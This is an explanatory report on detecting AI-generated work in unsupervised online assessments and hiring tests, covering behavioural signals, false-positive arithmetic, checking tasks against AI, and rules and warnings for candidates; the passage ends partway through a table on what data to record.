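# Detecting AI-done work in asynchronous online assessments from behavioural signals

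## What asynchronous assessments are and how AI enters them

An asynchronous assessment is a task that a candidate does online, at a time they choose, with no assessor present. Employers use these tasks to shortlist applicants from large pools, universities use them for marked coursework and to place new students, and training programmes use them to choose trainees.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, candidates have had cheap tools that can do much of this work for them. AI-done work is an answer that a candidate submits as their own but whose substance came from a generative AI tool. Assessors can look for it in the answer itself or in behavioural signals, which are evidence of how the candidate produced the answer. These signals are much harder to interpret than they look. They include how long each response took, whether the typing looks like composing or copying, whether several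 candidates gave the same answer, and whether a speaker seems to be reading aloud.

Organisations use asynchronous assessments mainly because they have so many people to assess. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British body for firms that recruit students and graduates, counted 141 applications per graduate role in its *Student Recruitment Report 2026*. A firm with ten such roles would need about 700 hours to give every applicant a half-hour interview. The graduate careers service Prospects Luminate attributes part of the rise in applications to AI and one-click application tools.

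The practice is older and more widespread in education. Newton (2025) surveyed 1,484 British undergraduates for *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* and found that 91% had written coursework that counted towards their degree and 55% had sat unsupervised online examinations. "Unsupervised", or "unproctored" in many sources, means that neither a person nor a recording system watches the candidate. The pandemic also moved supervised tests into the home. Hao and Fauss (2024), who work for the testing company ETS, report in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* that the company began offering at-home versions of two large admissions tests, TOEFL and GRE, in March 2020.

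### Three tasks

The University of Washington's *Application Process* for teaching assistants in its introductory programming courses includes asynchronous assessments. Applicants for Winter 2027 first film a one-minute personal statement and a three-minute "microteach", the opening of a lesson on a basic topic. Those who get through send a five-minute video in which they walk through a problem as if leading a class. Only the last round is face to face. In this 15-minute interview, applicants teach another short lesson and help a student through a programming problem in a simulated office hour.

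Three tasks of this general sort will serve as running examples.

- **A recorded teaching demo.** The candidate films a three-minute lesson on, say, while loops.
- **A problem set.** The candidate types answers to ten mathematics word problems.
- **Written debugging advice.** The candidate reads a beginner's faulty program, with a message asking for help, and writes a reply. Washington's office-hour simulation tests the same skill in person.

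AI enters each of these assessments differently. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and the answer back into the answer field within seconds, as Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. The debugging task is nearly as easy to hand over, since the program, the message and the reply are all text. For the teaching demo, AI can supply the explanation, the analogy and the script, but the candidate still has to deliver them at the whiteboard. Judging that delivery could mislead, because an applicant who sounds scripted may have rehearsed the demo thoroughly. The University of Washington tells applicants to rehearse until they are comfortable, though it also warns them not to recite "word for word robotically".

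### Degrees of use

In the debugging task, one candidate might write the whole reply and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. Another might ask for a hint about where the bug is, then write the reply alone. A third might give the chatbot rough notes and submit its rewritten version. A candidate relying more on AI could copy a complete reply, or hand the task to an AI agent, software that can open the page, type the answer and submit it without further help.

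A candidate who uses AI only to correct grammar still does the substance of the work, but one who copies a whole reply or has an agent do the task does not. For hints and rewriting, the answer depends on what the task is for. If the assessor wants to know whether the candidate can find a bug, a hint that names the bug does that work for them. If the assessor wants to know whether the candidate can explain things kindly to a beginner, the same hint matters much less, and having AI rewrite the explanation matters a great deal.

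In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) make a related distinction between augmentation, where AI works with the student, and automation, where it does the work. In their survey of a selective American college, students who used AI reported a lot of both. Use is also mixed within single pieces of work. Most students in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) used AI at one or two of five writing stages, and only 9% used it at all five.

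Candidates disagree about which uses of AI count as cheating. Newton asked students to describe what they had done with AI and say whether it was cheating. A dyslexic student who had AI turn research notes into first drafts, and then edited them heavily, called it cheating. A student who had ChatGPT write an essay plan and another who used it to rephrase an essay both said it was not. *It's OK Because* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways students justify AI use in academic writing, includes the arguments that AI did only "busywork" and that it resembles help from a university writing centre. Some of these justifications are self-serving, but the comparison with the writing centre has some merit.

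Whether using AI is cheating depends on the rules in force, which vary widely. Igor Chirikov, who led a large American survey of student AI use, told Kapoor of UC Berkeley in an interview that some courses allow AI even in examinations while others ban it completely. Rumage (2026) reports in *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* that technology companies are similarly split over coding tests. Two candidates might each paste their own draft into a chatbot for a language check and paste the result back, one applying to a programme that permits editing help and the other to a programme that forbids all AI. The logs of their sessions could be identical, even though only the second candidate broke a rule.

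### The answer and the record of its making

Hao and Fauss distinguish outcome data, the final responses that an assessor scores, from process data, the timestamped record of how the candidate produced them. For typed tasks, process data can include keystrokes, pastes, clicks, window changes and response time, measured from seeing a question to submitting its answer.

It is hard to tell from a short answer alone whether AI wrote it. Hao and Fauss compared test takers' essays with essays from ChatGPT using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly on essays averaging 400 to 600 words, but generally could not below about 100 words. The experiment dates from the first months of ChatGPT and used essays from a single test, but the method is inherently weaker on short texts because they give a detector less to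 analyse. A debugging reply may well be under 100 words, and the answer to a word problem may be one number. Editing weakens the evidence further, and Hao and Fauss concede that with enough revision nobody can tell for sure who or what wrote a text.

Process data can help when the text alone is not enough. Someone who retypes text from another source (copy-typing) tends to leave a different keystroke record from someone who composes at the keyboard, even if the final wording is the same. But the record doesn't show where the ideas came from, only how the words were entered. A candidate who drafts on paper and then types up the draft is also copy-typing. For the teaching demo, the log may contain little more than an upload time, so the video is both the answer and the only evidence of how the candidate performed it.

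### Counting right and wrong flags

Software or a reviewer turns these signals into flags. A flag marks a submission as unusual enough to review; it is not a finding of misconduct. In the following invented example, 20 of 100 candidates submitted AI-done work.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-done work | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Honest work | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

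The base rate is the share of all candidates who submit AI-done work, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The true positive rate is the share of candidates with AI-done work that the detector flags, 14 of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of honest candidates that it flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. People often misread the false positive rate as the chance that a flagged person is honest. Here, 8 of the 22 flagged candidates are honest, so that chance is 36%, and it rises as the base rate falls.

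Most detectors give each submission a score, and someone then chooses a threshold above which submissions are flagged. AUROC measures how well the scores rank AI-done cases above honest ones, without depending on that threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one AI-done case and one honest case in which the AI-done case scores higher. With 20 AI-done cases and 80 honest ones, there are 1,600 pairs, and if the AI-done case scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Hao and Fauss cite a convention that treats 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable and anything above 0.9 as outstanding. However, a detector with a good AUROC can still have a false positive rate that an assessor would not want to defend.

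### How common AI-done work is

The base rate in the table is invented because the many published figures measure other things. Headlines tend to conflate these figures.

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026). About 94% said they used generative AI to help with assessed work, and 12% said they put AI-generated text directly into that work, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. The 12% figure is closer to the share who submitted AI-done work, but it would include a student who was allowed to quote a chatbot and miss one who paraphrased a whole AI answer. Even whether students use AI at all is hard to measure by asking them. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which almost a third of students reported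 no AI use in their studies.

Students may deny cheating when asked directly, so some researchers use a list experiment. Newton gave one group of students six harmless statements, such as wearing glasses for reading, and asked only how many were true of them, so that nobody had to reveal which ones applied. A second group saw the same six plus a statement that they had used AI to cheat on an assessment in the past year. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of students who used AI to cheat. For example, averages of 2.50 and 2.72 would give an estimate of 22%.

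Newton's actual estimate was 21.9%, against 8.9% who said yes when asked directly. Protecting students' privacy makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 35%. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), an earlier Vietnamese study, found a similar gap between the two ways of asking. Both studies let students decide what "cheat" meant.

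Chirikov's survey, which reached more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in spring 2024, also used indirect questions. It found that at least 9% of AI users had cheated with AI, rising to 26% among daily users. Chirikov told Kapoor that these figures are conservative, because they count only students who recognised their use as forbidden, and that the survey already feels like something "from a past life". Smaller samples give roughly similar figures. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) reports that 28% of 49 respondents in one online master's course admitted to such cheating. In hiring, Prospects Luminate reports that one student in ten had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews.

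Official case counts are far lower than these estimates. A Guardian investigation, summarised by EdScoop (2025), found 5.1 AI cheating cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, the academic year that Newton's question covered. Newton's central estimate is about forty times higher. Official counts include only the cases that universities caught and recorded, so they depend at least as much on university procedures as on student behaviour.

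There is also group-level behavioural evidence of AI use. Rismanchian and colleagues studied a mathematics placement test that American colleges give both with and without supervision. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised sittings, but did not fall in supervised ones. This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but it does not show how many candidates used it, because a few candidates saving nearly all their time would produce the same average as many saving a little.

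**What employers suspect.** In the 2026 ISE survey, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection processes, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. This is a share of employers, so it is weak evidence of how common misconduct is among candidates. If only one candidate in 100 submitted AI-done work, an employer that assessed 300 people and noticed every case would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one. HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring 'overblown'* reports a survey by Clevry, an assessment vendor, in which 62% of HR and talent professionals believed candidates were using AI to cheat, but only 26% had seen evidence of it.

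The most quoted figure on cheating in hiring comes from Fabric, which sells AI-run job interviews with built-in cheating detection. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) reports that Fabric's software flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* (2026), from the American HR association SHRM, repeats the number as the share of candidates who "showed signs of cheating".

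According to the methodology note, an interview counts as cheating when the software estimates the probability of cheating at above 40%. An interview scored at 45% therefore counts as cheating, even though the same estimate makes honesty more likely. These were also live interviews with a machine, not tasks that candidates did in their own time.

The larger problem is the missing false positive rate. Vijayvergiya says that Fabric detects cheating in 85% of cases but doesn't say how often it flags honest candidates, and Fabric's *AI Interview Cheating Detection* acknowledges that no vendor will quote that figure. Without it, the share of candidates flagged can't show how many cheated, because that share equals the share who cheated times the true positive rate, plus the honest share times the false positive rate. If the 85% is accurate and 38.5% of candidates are flagged, then 45% cheated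 if there are no false positives, 28% if the false positive rate is 20%, and 15% if it is 30%. At a false positive rate of 38.5%, the same share would be flagged even if nobody cheated.

Measuring the base rate would require a random sample of candidates doing the same task under the same rule, and an independent way to establish what each of them did. The closest practical substitute is a retest, a second, supervised test that checks an unsupervised result, but even then a candidate who does worse because of nerves can look dishonest. An assessor without a measured base rate is better off trying several, perhaps 5%, 20% and 40%, and checking whether the decision about a flagged candidate would be the same under each.

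## Testing whether a task still measures the candidate

In a screening task, assessors infer from good work that a candidate is able. This works as long as able people submit good work much more often than other people do. AI weakens the inference because candidates can now submit good work that they couldn't have done themselves.

Suppose 200 people apply to a training programme and 40 of them are qualified. If everyone works honestly, 70% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest pass the task. Now suppose a random 30% of applicants use AI, and all of these AI users pass.

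| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Pass if nobody uses AI | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Pass if 30% use AI | 32 | 59 | 91 |

If every applicant works honestly, 44 people pass and 28 of them, or 64%, are qualified. If some applicants use AI, the qualified share falls to 35%. Those who pass then include 12 qualified and 48 unqualified AI users, along with about 20 qualified and 11 unqualified honest applicants.

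Slightly more qualified people pass than before, but so do 43 more unqualified people, whose work looks just as good. If the programme can interview only 44 people and picks them at random from those who passed, it will meet about 15 qualified applicants instead of 28. Raising the pass mark could make this worse, because if the AI's answers still score above it, the higher mark will exclude only honest applicants.

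AI use makes a pass weaker evidence that an applicant is qualified, regardless of how many applicants are qualified. When nobody uses AI, a qualified applicant is seven times as likely to pass as an unqualified one (70% against 10%). When 30% of applicants use AI, a qualified applicant is only about twice as likely to pass (79% against 37%).

The example assumes that 30% of applicants use AI and that every AI user passes. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over*, the psychologist Louis Hickman cites an industry survey in which nearly a third of applicants used AI on unsupervised high-stakes tests, but other estimates are much lower. If 10% used AI, 49% of those who passed would be qualified. At 30% use, the share would be 42% if only half of the AI users passed. If none of them passed, it would stay at 64%, but the programme would lose the qualified applicants who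 had relied on AI. An assessor can test whether AI passes the task, but can't easily find out how many candidates use it.

### What a model can do with each task

The problem set is the most vulnerable to AI of the three running examples. Until late 2024, quantitative questions seemed fairly safe because language models often did badly on them. Hickman then gave commercial pre-employment tests for entry-level professional jobs to OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He concluded that few unsupervised tests, if any, would stay safe.

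Shaban, Rose and Reid report in *Many cheat few succeed* that GPT-4 scored at the 12th percentile on a commercial quantitative test in 2024, and that o1 scored at the 95th on the same items some months later. The three work for a test vendor that argues against trying to build "AI-proof" questions, so they have an interest in the result, but it fits what others have found. Newton notes that even GPT-4 could pass standardised multiple-choice examinations up to postgraduate medical level.

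Both models are now old. Software Engineering Daily's *The Technical Interview Is Broken* (2026), an interview with the head of the coding-test company HackerRank, opens with the premise that a language model can solve any classic algorithm question in one attempt. Ten mathematics word problems are easier than that, and the questions contain all the information a model needs to solve them. Asking candidates to show their working doesn't help much, because a model can write the working too.

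For the debugging task, a model can find the fault, explain it and write a patient reply pitched at a beginner. But it lacks local context, such as whether the class has covered functions yet, how much of a solution staff may give away, and what the same student asked last week. Its reply can be correct and still be poor if it relies on something the class hasn't learned.

Local context protects the task only while the candidate has it and the model doesn't. If the assessor includes the course notes in the instructions, a candidate can paste them into the model along with the task. If the assessor leaves them out, an honest applicant from outside the university lacks the same information as the model. A task built on local knowledge therefore suits current students better than new applicants.

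Because candidates have to deliver the teaching demo themselves, the recording can show whether they speak clearly and keep to time, even if AI wrote the script. It is weaker evidence that they can devise an explanation, because there is no live pupil whose confusion would force them to abandon the script and try something else.

Assessors sometimes ask about the candidate's own history, such as a time they struggled with loops and what helped. A model can easily invent a believable answer, and a marker who has never met the candidate can't tell it from a true one. The question becomes useful when someone can later ask the candidate about the details.

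AI may not help much with personal writing. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) found that heavier estimated AI use in college admissions essays went with lower predicted chances of admission, especially among poorer applicants. This held after controlling for academic credentials and writing style. The finding is a correlation, and struggling applicants may have turned to AI more, but it is a reason not to assume that every AI user passes.

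### How to check a task

The most direct check is to let AI take the test.

1. Write down which ability the task should measure, how markers will score it and what counts as a pass.
2. Give several current models exactly what candidates receive, and run each model several times. Include quick attempts and attempts in which a person spends an hour or so improving the result.
3. Mix the outputs with real submissions from people known to be strong or weak on other evidence, such as their later teaching. Use submissions from before ChatGPT or from supervised sittings, so that their authorship is not in doubt. Give everything the same format.
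4. Have the usual markers grade the whole set without knowing where each piece came from.
5. Once the grades are final, ask the markers which pieces involved AI, and let them answer "unsure".
6. Compare the scores.

The main check is whether AI outputs pass and how many honest candidates they outscore. A second useful check is to have a model improve some of the weaker submissions and measure how much this narrows the gap with the strong ones. If weak candidates with AI score about the same as strong candidates without it, the task no longer separates them.

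A few runs can show that a task is compromised, but it takes many more to show that it is safe. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true pass rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). A model that fails after one quick request may also succeed when given a hint or more time.

If a computer scores the task, as with the problem set, the assessor can compare the scores directly, without human markers. The debugging reply does need them. For the teaching demo, several people could each perform one script they wrote and one a model wrote, which would separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the delivery.

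### Whether markers can tell

Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, ran something close to this check at two British business schools. For each school they prepared 21 pieces of coursework, seven for each undergraduate year. In each set of seven, three were real student submissions, one weak, one middling and one first-class. Another three were the same submissions with parts changed by the researchers using ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT wrote the seventh from the assignment instructions, with a researcher prompting it for up to 90 minutes.

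Two pairs of markers at each school graded the work, agreed on their marks and then guessed which pieces involved AI. The four pairs were right 86%, 43%, 33% and 33% of the time. Since 12 of the 21 pieces involved AI, a marker who guessed AI for every piece would have been right 57% of the time.

These figures understate the markers' accuracy because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. At one school, the two pairs made a total of 25 firm guesses, all of them right. One of those pairs was unsure about 14 of its 21 pieces and had some help from the researchers with the other seven. At the other school, only about half of the 31 firm guesses were right, and the markers mistook unaltered student work for AI work six times.

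The best pair included a lecturer who led two of the modules, had taught their students in groups of about 20, and had a good idea of how they wrote. An employer reading answers from 300 strangers lacks that knowledge. The pair also relied on signs such as flawless grammar and rigid structure, which Kofinas and colleagues expect to disappear as models improve.

The marks are more worrying than the guesses. The six pieces that ChatGPT wrote alone scored between 55 and 70, well above the pass mark. Averaged over all four pairs, the weak student submissions scored 41 and the first-class ones 61. After ChatGPT changed parts of them, they averaged about 44 and 60, so partial help narrowed the gap from about 20 marks to 16. A student who let ChatGPT do everything could expect a mark close to that of a strong student. The sample was small, with six original submissions in each grade band, but the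 model was also far weaker than anything a candidate would use now.

Kofinas and colleagues compared assignments with different degrees of realism and found that realism made very little difference to detection, although universities often hope that realistic assignments will resist AI better than traditional ones. All the assignments were written work. The researchers left out class presentations because they expected AI to have little effect on them, so the experiment provides no evidence about the teaching demo.

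The markers knew beforehand that some of the work involved AI, which may have changed their grading. Three of the four pairs gave original first-class work lower marks than it had first received. Kofinas and colleagues suspect that the markers penalised work that seemed "too perfect". That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of unwarned markers. Work chosen for its high mark also tends to score lower when someone else marks it, because the first mark was partly luck. An assessor can avoid influencing the markers by telling them only that they are helping to test the task, and explaining the AI involvement after they have submitted their grades.

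Newton summarises other blinded studies with similar results. ChatGPT's essays matched or beat those of university students, and markers had difficulty spotting them. Even markers who suspected AI were not confident enough to start a misconduct case.

### What happens when real candidates have AI

A candidate with access to AI won't necessarily submit what the AI would have submitted alone. They may misread its answer, overrule it when it is right or barely use it. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment with 112 students on an asynchronous graduate course in time series analysis at Georgia Tech in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be allowed AI in either the first midterm exam or the second, but not both. Software recorded every sitting and blocked copying and pasting.

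In the first examination, the two groups' median scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). In the second, the group with AI had a significantly higher median (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that this group had learned from the other group's experience with AI. They also report that AI raised scores at the lower and upper quartiles of the second examination, but their published confidence intervals don't support this. The intervals overlap at both quartiles, and at the lower one the interval for students without AI is higher. Students who used AI often or for a long time did no better than others.

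This effect is smaller than Hickman's, but the conditions were very different from an unsupervised problem set. The students had permission to use AI, knew that software was recording them, could consult their notes in either condition and had to retype any question they wanted to ask the AI. The instructions told them to use AI for assistance and not to rely on it. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, access to advanced AI tools raised scores in bioprocess engineering examinations by an average of 36%. The Georgia Tech experiment shows that access to AI can have a small effect on examination scores, but not how a candidate would do by copying out a model's answers.

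The best evidence against widespread damage comes from real job applicants. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared large archives of scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test from before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes were close to zero and went in different directions. A change as large as the one in the 200-applicant example, where the pass rate rises from 22% to 45%, would be obvious in real scores.

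Average scores can still change very little when a fair number of applicants use AI, because the change is the share of applicants who use it multiplied by their average gain. If 5% of applicants each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible. If 30% did, it would rise by 0.3, which would be easy to notice. Dabdoub and Pool's results therefore make it unlikely that AI use was both common and effective on those three tests. However, many applicants could have tried AI without gaining much, because models were still poor at quantitative questions for much of the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

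Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, also found no systematic relationship between applicants' reported AI use and their scores for potential job fit. This is weaker evidence than the archives because it relies on applicants admitting that they used AI in a test that could get them a job.

An assessor can check their own task by giving the same people supervised and unsupervised versions of it. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) used this design with 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces. If the two sets of scores rank people in much the same order, the unsupervised task is still measuring something about them. If the order changes a lot, AI use is one possible reason, along with nerves, practice and distractions at home.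 The comparison needs candidates with an incentive to do well, because volunteers with nothing at stake have little reason to use AI.

### Anthropic's take-home test

A task that passes the check once doesn't stay safe for long. The most detailed public account of this comes from Anthropic, whose own models kept beating its hiring test. Tristan Hume, who leads work on making the company's software run faster, designed the test and describes it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026). Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip. The score was the number of clock cycles the program took, so it didn't depend on a marker's judgement. Candidates could use AI because they would use it in the job.

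About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half from early 2024, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Hume considers it a good predictor, particularly for people with little experience on paper, though he supports this with examples rather than statistics.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the time limit. He found where that model began to struggle, started a new version of the task from that point, and cut the time limit to two hours.

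The second version lasted several months. An early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then got stuck at an apparent limit on memory speed, as most humans had. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score for that time, set by someone who had used an earlier Claude heavily. If Hume had ended the test when the model got stuck, he would have underestimated what a persistent candidate could achieve with it.

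Hume next tried a problem based on some of his own hardest work. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he hadn't thought of. After he closed it off, the model at first failed to find the best solution, but it solved the problem when he gave it more time to reason. Hume thinks he chose badly, because many engineers had struggled with similar problems and the model had probably trained on their solutions.

The version that finally worked used unusual programming puzzles with a tiny set of permitted instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and colleagues less familiar with the puzzles confirmed that people could still beat it. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work, but the puzzles look much less like the job. Hume concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Kofinas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coursework after finding that realism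 gave no protection.

With unlimited time, the best human solution to the original problem was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced by January 2026. This is of little use to assessors, because few applicants would spend days on a screening task. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so Hume's result with the puzzles may already be out of date. Hume could test models before their release, but other assessors can only rerun their checks when a major new model comes out and before each recruitment round.

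A task can also fail because the ability it measures no longer matters much. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) writes that in October 2026 he stopped giving coding interviews to candidates for his teams at Anthropic. He had found small coding challenges a weak but useful predictor of success. He says that now that Claude is better at them, his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. Catching every AI user would not solve this problem, because he would learn little even from a score earned without AI.

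Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found a broader shift of the same kind, in which hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI far more than most employers, so its priorities may not apply elsewhere. A teaching assistant helping a confused student in person still needs to understand the student's program. For that job, the ability to find a bug unaided is still worth testing, although an unsupervised written reply has become a poor way to test it.

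## Setting the rules and deciding what to record

The same log can come from a permitted or a forbidden use of AI, so an assessor needs to know the rule to interpret it. If the instructions for the debugging task don't mention AI, even a pasted AI reply can't be evidence that the candidate broke a rule.

Even before chatbots, whether something counted as cheating depended on the rules. Vahid, Downey and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Several Low-Effort Cheating-Reduction Methods in a CS1 Class*, define cheating as submitting someone else's code in a way that violates the class's policies. An assessor therefore has to set a specific rule before the first candidate starts. Candidates disagree about whether planning or rephrasing with AI is cheating, and "do not use AI" doesn't tell them whether grammar checkers, translation tools and the AI summaries at the top of search results are allowed.

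### A ban, disclosure or free use

An assessor can ban AI, allow it if candidates disclose it, or let candidates use it freely. Each rule might read as follows for the three example tasks.

| Task | Ban | Permission with disclosure | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching demo | "Plan and present this lesson without AI. You may use notes and rehearse as often as you like." | "You may ask AI for examples or for comments on your plan. Write the script yourself, and list what you took from AI." | "Prepare in any way you like, including with AI. We may ask you to teach the topic again live." |
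| Problem set | "Solve each problem without AI, web searches or other people. You may use paper and a calculator." | "You may ask AI what a question means, but not how to solve it. Mark the questions where you did this." | "You may use any tool, including AI. You are responsible for every answer." |
| Debugging advice | "Find the bug and write your reply without AI. An ordinary spellchecker is fine." | "Find the bug yourself. If you use AI to improve your wording, submit your own draft as well." | "Use any tool you would use in the job. We will score how well your reply would help this student." |

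A ban on AI use suits a task that measures unaided ability. If candidates could use a model freely on the problem set, it would measure almost nothing about their own ability, since a model can solve every question. But if many candidates ignore the ban and nobody checks, those who obey it are at a disadvantage because they compete against answers from a model.

Disclosure works best when the task has parts that markers can judge separately. In the debugging task, a candidate who submits both drafts lets the marker judge the diagnosis apart from the explanation, and also accounts for the paste in the log. Candidates will disclose honestly only if they believe it won't count against them, so markers shouldn't see the declarations unless they need them for scoring.

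The argument for letting candidates use AI freely is that the job itself involves AI. An assessment vendor told HRreview that using AI effectively is increasingly a workplace skill and "not necessarily something to penalise". Anthropic allowed AI in its take-home test for a similar reason. Free use also removes most of the reasons for monitoring, because using AI doesn't break the rules. Free use can favour candidates who pay for better models, though an employer could reduce that advantage by giving everyone the same tool.

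Whichever rule applies, the instructions should also tell candidates what the software records, what happens after a flag and how to ask for an adjustment. NHS Employers, which advises health service employers in England, suggests stating in job descriptions and application forms that the employer monitors AI use. It recommends taking HR and legal advice before adopting such a policy.

### Warnings to job applicants

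The best evidence on whether stating a rule changes behaviour comes from two experiments by Robie and colleagues. They were part of the study of pre-hire tests that found no systematic link between AI use and job-fit scores. Dobson (2026), in *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?*, attributes the study to the University of Waterloo, but the study's lead author works at Wilfrid Laurier University, in the same Canadian city.

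The first experiment, in the third quarter of 2024, covered 5,675 applicants. A control group saw no warning, and the others saw one of three:

- **Consequences:** AI is prohibited, and using it "may lead to further review of your answers".
- **Educational:** everyone should have an equal chance, and AI gives some applicants an unfair advantage.
- **Reasoning:** authentic answers give a truer picture of the applicant and a better match with the role.

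All three reduced the share of applicants who reported using AI, but evidence that the consequences warning worked best was limited. There was little AI use to reduce, as fewer than 3% of applicants reported using generative AI. Up to 19% reported using it in combination with tools such as search engines, so the reported rate depended heavily on how the question defined AI use.

The second experiment, a year later, tested only the consequences warning, on 3,356 applicants. Robie (2026), in *The "Synthetic Talent" Surge*, describes it as a randomised trial in which reported use was 23.3% without the warning and 10.6% with it. This large drop came from a trial with no other warning for comparison, but Dobson's article merges the two experiments, which makes the consequences warning look clearly the most effective of the three.

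Both experiments relied on applicants to report their own AI use. Someone who has just read that AI is prohibited has more reason to deny using it. If the warning led just over half of the applicants who would have admitted using AI to deny it instead, that could explain the whole drop without any change in behaviour. That much denial is plausible, since Newton found more than twice as much AI cheating when he asked indirectly as when he asked directly. Comparing response times between the two groups, or asking about AI use through a list experiment, would help separate deterrence from denial.

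The assessment company Talogy found a similar drop with a pledge not to use AI, search engines or other tools. In its study of more than 2,000 participants, reported by TechIntelPro, unauthorised help fell from 28% to 13%. Talogy has a commercial interest in the result, but the warning and the pledge both take so little effort that an assessor could reasonably use one on this evidence. Robie and colleagues found no sign that their warning made applicants feel less fairly treated.

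Even if the reports were accurate, a warning only reduces AI use and can't identify anyone who carries on. It can also make a detector's flags less reliable. For example, a detector might flag 70% of AI users and 10% of honest applicants. If 23.3% of 1,000 applicants use AI, the detector flags about 163 AI users and 77 honest applicants, so 32% of those flagged are honest. If a warning cuts AI use to 10.6%, the detector flags about 74 AI users and 89 honest applicants, so 55% of those flagged are honest. The warning has still reduced cheating, but the assessor now has to be more careful with each flag.

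According to Dobson, applicants in the study used AI mainly to handle difficult questions or clarify confusing instructions, not to save time. The researchers suggest that clearer instructions and practice questions could also reduce AI use. Unlike monitoring, these measures require no extra data about the candidate.

### Recording as a deterrent

Recording candidates may deter AI use even if nobody analyses the data. *Plagiarism Deterrence in CS1 Through Keystroke Data* (Hart, Mano and Edwards, 2023) provides early evidence from two terms of a first programming course. Students who had to submit a log of their keystrokes along with their code were less likely to plagiarise. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, summarise the effect as less self-reported temptation and slightly less plagiarism. The 2023 study appeared only months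 after ChatGPT's release, so it is mainly evidence about copied code.

A newer survey shows that deterrence depends on what students believe. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) studied an introductory programming course that banned AI and required students to use Provena, a tool that records how they write their code. The instructors did not use the recordings to accuse anyone that term. Even so, 51% of the 73 students in the analysis agreed that Provena deterred them from using unauthorised help, while 37% thought it deterred others. 56% said they understood what data it collected, and some thought it only counted keystrokes.

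The survey had no comparison class, so it can't show how much cheating Provena prevented. 60% of students still believed their classmates used unauthorised help at least somewhat frequently. Tran and colleagues suggest that students may need to see some enforcement before they believe anyone is stopping the cheating.

Most students accepted the recording, and 70% would have been happy to keep using Provena if it had no bugs. Their most common worry, shared by half, was that the tool would flag their normal habits as suspicious, while 22% felt pressure from being recorded. One student tried to make their programming "less messy". This is a problem for detection as well as for learning, because false starts and corrections help distinguish composing from copying. Tran and colleagues advise instructors to tell students what the tool records and that messy work is normal, but not to reveal the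 detection rules.

Vahid and colleagues tried to reduce cheating mainly by talking to students about it. They combined a class discussion of integrity, a quiz on what the rules allowed, a mid-term reminder, a demonstration of the instructors' tools and a chance to withdraw submissions. They report that when they repeated this with a second instructor, the share of suspiciously similar programs fell from 55.5% to 19%, and time spent rose from 13 minutes to 24. The extra time suggests that students did more of the work themselves, though disguising copied code takes time too. An instructor could return to the subject over several weeks of the course, whereas an employer may have only one page of instructions.

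### What to record

Some kinds of data reveal far more about a candidate's life than others, and the most intrusive are not always the most useful.

| Data | What it can add | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start and submit times | Total time, including breaks | Low, though times can hint at a candidate's working hours |
| Time per question | Which answers came unusually fast or slowly | Low to moderate, since delays can reflect a disability or interruptions at home |
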